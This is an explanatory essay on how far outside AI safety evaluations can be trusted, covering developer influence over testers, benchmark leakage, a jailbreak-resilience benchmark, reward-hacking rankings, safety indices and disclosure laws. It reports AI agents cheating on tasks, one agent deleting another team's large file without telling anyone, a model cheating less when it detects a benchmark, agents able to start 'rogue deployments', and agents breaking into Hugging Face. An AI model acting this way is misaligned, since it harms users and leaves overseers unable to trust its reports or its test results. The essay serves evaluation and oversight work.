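A developer can influence an outside test by choosing which version of the model the tester gets, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. The report may also need the developer's approval, as METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's. Often the developer decides whether the test happens at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's policy 25% for having outsiders replicate its evaluations, because OpenAI promises to work with outside testers only if it thinks a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

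Developers can also bias the results by choosing which testers to rehire. Suppose there are 50 strict testers and 50 lenient ones, and developers renew 60% of the strict testers' contracts each year and 90% of the lenient testers'. After five years, about four strict testers and 30 lenient ones remain, so the typical report is much more favorable even though every tester has reported honestly.

There is little direct evidence that testers who rely on developers' goodwill have softened findings or agreed to leave them out, though outsiders can't count such cases. Some of these testers have published unwelcome findings. According to the news site Forkast, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reported in May 2026 that AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments".

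Access may be a bigger problem than money for outside evaluators. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, warns that their access is already significantly limited and that tighter security will restrict it further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have never seen a developer's live internal systems. It argues for placing assessors inside the company, citing nuclear power, where on-site evaluation is common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes moving from tests of a model to audits of the whole organisation, including its security and governance. An auditor could check whether the filters described in a system card are switched on in every product, which testing the model alone cannot establish.

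An assessor who works inside a company for months depends on it even more, at least for entry to the building and the staff's cooperation. One remedy would be a common fund that all developers pay into, with a regulator choosing the tester. Developers would still control some of the tester's access, but they couldn't drop a tester for being strict.

Developers now have an incentive to pay as little as possible for a test that lets them cite an outside tester. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A narrow test by a respected firm may impress readers as much as a thorough one.

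*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects more broadly that outside testing reverses the burden of proof by letting developers carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when developers should have to show that it is safe. The essay adds that the UK AI Security Institute itself says its evaluations aren't comprehensive assessments of safety. This is a good reason not to treat a clean result as proof that a system is safe, but a weaker reason to give up on outside tests, because a regulator that put the burden on developers would still need someone to check their evidence.

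### Secret questions and how they leak

An independent tester can still get a misleading score if the model has already seen the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, note that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming-contest problems but none of ten recent ones. Keeping test questions secret guards against this contamination and makes it harder to train a model narrowly for one test.

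Keeping a benchmark secret also hides its mistakes. Truong and colleagues therefore propose keeping a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answer keys, private while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board likewise keeps live SAT questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

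They would also hide the scoring thresholds, which seems a mistake. A reader can't interpret a result like METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing how the tester scored it, and publishing the scoring rule wouldn't reveal any of the questions.

A secret test given to a commercial model may no longer be secret from the developer by the time its next model comes out. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the tester has to send the full text of every question there, whereas a student who sits the SAT remembers a few questions at most. The developer may log the questions, and the logs may end up in training data, accidentally or deliberately. The tester keeps the answer key, but the developer can pay people to write another.

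A tester can ask for a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, or use only part of the set each time. If the tester draws 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000 for every test, a developer that logs everything will have seen about 41% of the pool after five tests. The tester therefore has to keep writing new questions, which costs money. The safest arrangement is to run the model on the tester's own machines, though developers of closed models reasonably worry that the model could be stolen.

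### NIST's hidden tests

NIST launched an evaluation platform in July 2026. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), some participants submit datasets that nobody else can see, with a task to perform on them, and others submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. If the models also run there, their developers never receive the questions.

NIST also addresses selective reporting. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST posts results for every system submitted and names the organisation behind each one. A company couldn't enter 27 variants and reveal only the best, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to enter.

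The programme is also very small. It opened with three tests and results from a single example model. The tests cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking genetic variants, and recognising emergencies in images. None measures whether a model deceives people or helps them cause harm. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on other tasks and says that its results aren't endorsements, though a vendor might still present a first place as an endorsement.

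Another part of NIST, the centre known as CAISI, works on dangerous capabilities. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It helped Scale AI develop a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 600 unpublished questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have dangerous uses.

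The government chose the subject and is supposed to draw the conclusions, while Scale supplied most of the test-writing expertise. Scale also hopes to build more such tests for the government, so it has a commercial reason to show that they are needed. That is a reason for someone else to check DualChem's questions, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### What MLCommons published and withheld

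MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, had to decide how much an outsider should see when it tested resistance to jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They put each request to a model plainly and then rewrote it using known jailbreak techniques. The main measure is the difference:

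resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack.

Across eight openly available models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models, which implies that it averaged about zero for the other five. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

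A small gap can therefore mislead. A model that gave unsafe answers 30% of the time both with and without a jailbreak would have a gap of zero, the best possible score. A developer could also shrink the gap by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Maple and colleagues recommend reading the gap alongside the model's ordinary safety score and its capabilities. The benchmark would be harder to game if it also wrapped harmless requests in the same jailbreaks and counted the refusals.

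MLCommons published its scoring rubric and its graders' error rates. It withheld the attack prompts, the code, the names of the specific attacks and the set-up of the AI graders, because criminals could use the attacks and developers could train against them. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

MLCommons also withheld each model's results for each kind of harm, mainly because they weren't accurate enough. The AI graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and 24 requests were too few for a precise estimate. A model that answered all 24 safely could still have a true failure rate as high as 11.7%, at 95% confidence. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and it expects to publish them once it can state a margin of error. For weapons of mass destruction,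 it expects to only ever publish results pooled across models.

It is sensible to withhold inaccurate results and keep working attacks secret, but outside scrutiny has been limited. So far it has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own members. Staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia helped write the report, and MLCommons showed preliminary results to its working group before publication. Company staff bring useful expertise, but a company that helps run a secret test may learn things about it that its rivals don't.

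### Gray Swan's ranking of models that cheat

Gray Swan, whose automated attacker Anthropic used on Fable 5.1, launched a public safety ranking called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private and says it publishes every result. It can test rival developers' models under the same rules, so its ranking avoids the empty cells found in developers' own comparison tables.

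The tracker's test of reward hacking covers 20 models. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. Further results come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) and the tracker itself.

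| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

News reports contrasted the first and last rows. That comparison makes Google look worse than it should, because its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The difference between the two OpenAI models is probably too small to matter. Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the ranking suggests.

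A second test gives a reason for caution about the Claude results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. On peralice's wider benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, whereas the two models were level in Gray Swan's test. The two tests use different tasks, so both results could be right, but the ranking clearly depends on the test.

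Gray Swan also has customers among the companies it ranks. It has published an independence policy and a way to report errors, and it keeps its test questions private so that customers can't simply prepare for them. Critics could still ask whether paying customers get advance notice of what it measures.

### Grading companies as well as models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine developers across 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protections. In July 2026, Anthropic ranked first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Planning for existential risk was the weakest area, with no company scoring above a D+.

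This approach corrects a fault that the tracker can't. A company's model may score well on every test even if the company has no procedure for stopping a launch. The experts criticised xAI because its danger thresholds had no connection to its release decisions. A company can't fix that by training a larger model or rerunning a benchmark.

But the experts relied mostly on documents from public sources and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Answering the survey is one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A developer could reasonably say that this indicator measures agreement with the institute as much as safety. The experts also set their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a single indicator mattered.

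The index also goes out of date quickly. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment using evidence up to June 3, about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can test widely and still fail to contain a test, but a buyer reading the grade in August might have missed that distinction.

Rankings could redirect competition towards safety if buyers and job candidates cared about them. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework is consistent with this, but Meta also had legal deadlines to meet. In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits, even though this was bound to count against them in the rankings. Commercial rivalry seems to have influenced them more than the grades did.

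Whether a ranking gets gamed depends on the easiest way to climb it. A company may be able to climb the index most easily by publishing a longer policy, and the tracker by training a model to recognize tests. A ranking does more good when the easiest way to climb it is to fix the problem. On Gray Swan's chemical-weapons test, an attacker breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of single attempts, which would give about even odds of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably. A company can improve that figure only by making attacks more expensive, although it could still focus on the methods that FAR.AI uses.

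The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes another ranking, which averages six tests of high-risk behaviour. When there are several rankings, companies have less reason to game any one of them, but they can advertise whichever one they win.

### What a test report should contain

Reporting standards try to make any score easier to check. STREAM, published in 2025, covers reports of dangerous-capability evaluations, starting with chemistry and biology. It asks developers to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, and how they elicited the model's best performance. It also asks them to report how humans did on the same test and how the results affected their conclusion. On the last point, OpenAI's virus test for GPT-6 Astra would do better than its self-improvement test, because only the virus test had a stated threshold.

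*Audit Cards* (2025) adds information about the testers: who they are, what access they had, what protected the process from interference and who reviewed the work. These details could show readers how far a tester depended on the developer. Canada's government gives similar advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but tells evaluators to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test.

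These standards rely on someone filling in the form. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead collect public results automatically and show readers what is missing. Their system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results, and asks four questions about each one:

- **Reproducibility.** Are the settings needed to rerun the test public?
- **Completeness.** How much of a list of 28 items about the benchmark and its results is available?
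- **Provenance.** Did the developer or an outsider report the score?
- **Comparability.** Did different testers use the same settings and get similar scores?

At least one basic setting is missing for 96.5% of results, usually the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In those cases, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none.

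For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party has reported a score. Different organisations reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the system applies the same 5% limit even to tests with very few questions.

The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the required information, or about three of the 28 items. The system draws much of its background information from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had, so a missing item may be public somewhere the software didn't look.

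Only 0.8% of the safety results in the collection come solely from developers, which seems to contradict the mapping of system cards, where developers ran 68% of the evaluations. The figures probably differ because the collection relies on public leaderboards, and many of the tests in system cards are private and never reach them. Most of the in-house tests behind a release decision don't get the outside checks that public benchmarks get.

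In *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval Coalition tells officials to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact". The coalition gives no grades or seals of approval, so developers have less to advertise. A developer could still fill in all 28 items for a bad test. In MSSBench, for example, image size gave away the answers. A standard of this kind would have helped readers rerun the test, but it would not have warned them about that flaw.

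### Which duties are binding

Until recently, all of these standards were voluntary. Several laws now require some disclosure, but they differ in how much developers must disclose and to whom. The table shows these laws as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What developers must do | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Large developers must say how far outsiders were involved, but needn't involve any |
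| EU AI Act | Binding on general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Test models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | The developer may run the tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model | Expected, with exceptions |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Publish a safety framework | An independent audit every year |
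| White House accord | Voluntary | Set up internal safety teams | Hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 |

California's law most directly addresses the late and missing model cards of 2025. Developers must publish their reports by the time they deploy a model, so xAI couldn't lawfully repeat its six-week delay after releasing Grok 4. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. But large developers only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and these needn't include the settings or the number of attempts. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies with the strictest duties, those with revenue above $500 million.

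The EU requires more testing, but much of the evidence goes to regulators, who can demand details that a company would never publish. Buyers and outside researchers may learn little. The AI Office also needs its own tests. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes grants for this work, including $200,000 for Apart Research to run evaluations of manipulation before the August deadline. Enforcement of the law thus relies partly on philanthropic money, as the rest of outside testing does.

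According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Illinois's mandatory audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, which include publishing a framework that the company writes itself. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had kept all its commitments even if those commitments were minimal.

The White House audits don't exist yet. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the December 31 deadline for hiring an external auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor who starts on time won't yet have them to check against. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the last day, long before any auditing is done.

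If the law or an auditor will hold a developer to its own framework, the developer has a reason to make vague promises, because a precise threshold is riskier to commit to than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized". The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A regulator could remove much of this incentive by setting minimum thresholds itself, once researchers agree on what they should be.
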